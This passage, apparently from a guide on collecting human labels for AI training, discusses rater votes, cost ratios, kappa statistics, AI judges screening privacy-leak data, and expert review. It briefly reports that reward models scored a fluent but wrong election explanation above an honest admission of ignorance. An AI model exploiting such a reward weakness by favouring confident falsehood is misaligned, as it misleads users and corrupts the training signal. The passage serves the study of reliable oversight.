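Whether those checks are worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed leak is than an unnecessary check. If it is 50 times as bad, the company should check any answer with more than about a 2% chance of containing a leak. After a 1–1 split the chance is 3.7%, so the answer should go to the specialist. These numbers hold only if raters make mistakes independently. A second ordinary rater adds less if most people overlook the same subtle leaks.

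Rarity also affects how many votes each training example should get. If only one answer in 50 contains a leak, finding each example takes about 50 screening votes. This acts like a cost ratio of 50, for which the value formula gives an optimum of about nine votes per example when items are equally hard and p = 0.8. Tamber and colleagues reduced the human screening by having AI models write the scenarios and screen the responses. People saw a pair of responses only if three AI judges all agreed that at least one response leaked. As a result, leaks that one of the judges missed may never reach a human rater.

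Tamber and colleagues' raters first gave their own judgment, then saw an AI-written comparison of the information in the two responses and could revise their answers. This preserves an independent first vote and helps people catch details they overlooked, but an omission in the AI's comparison could mislead all the raters in the same way. The company should store both the first and the revised votes.

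Raw agreement is a poor guide to how reliable labels are when the fault is rare. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters also marked whether a response left out something the task required. They agreed 75.8% of the time, but they marked only 16.5% of responses. Two people marking at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time, so kappa was only 0.12. For the leak labels, agreement was 78.4% and kappa was 0.56, which is much better evidence that raters were recognizing the same problems.

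### Expert judgement of long work

A legal memo or a large piece of code can take so long to review that the cost ratio is low, even if the work was expensive to produce. In that case, a sensible default for training data is the plan used in *Counsel*, in which each piece gets one careful review and a small sample gets extra reviewers.

More votes from non-experts are not a good substitute for expert judgment. Anthropic's researchers did not expect their crowd workers to check facts thoroughly, and found that the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Five such raters would mostly make the same mistake. Anthropic's reward models had a similar weakness. They scored a fluent explanation of the US presidential election much higher than an honest admission of ignorance, even though the explanation wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number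 a candidate needs to win.

Giving raters the right material can matter more than adding raters. Tamber and colleagues' raters saw the two final responses but not the long record of emails and files behind them. To judge whether a response left something out, they largely had to compare it with the other response. If both left out the same fact, ten raters would probably have missed it, so paying one reviewer to read the full record would have been a better use of the money.

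If a single decision depends on the result, such as whether a piece of work is safe to use, the company can ask two experts to judge the work separately and give reasons. If they disagree, they can examine the disputed point together before the company pays for a third full review. Suppose each review takes an hour and the experts disagree on 10 of 40 pieces. Third reviews of those 10 pieces would take 10 hours of expert time, and so would a half-hour discussion of each piece between the two experts. A third review settles the vote, but a discussion may uncover an error that one of the experts missed. The experts should record their verdicts before they talk, because agreement reached in discussion isn't independent evidence that the answer is right.
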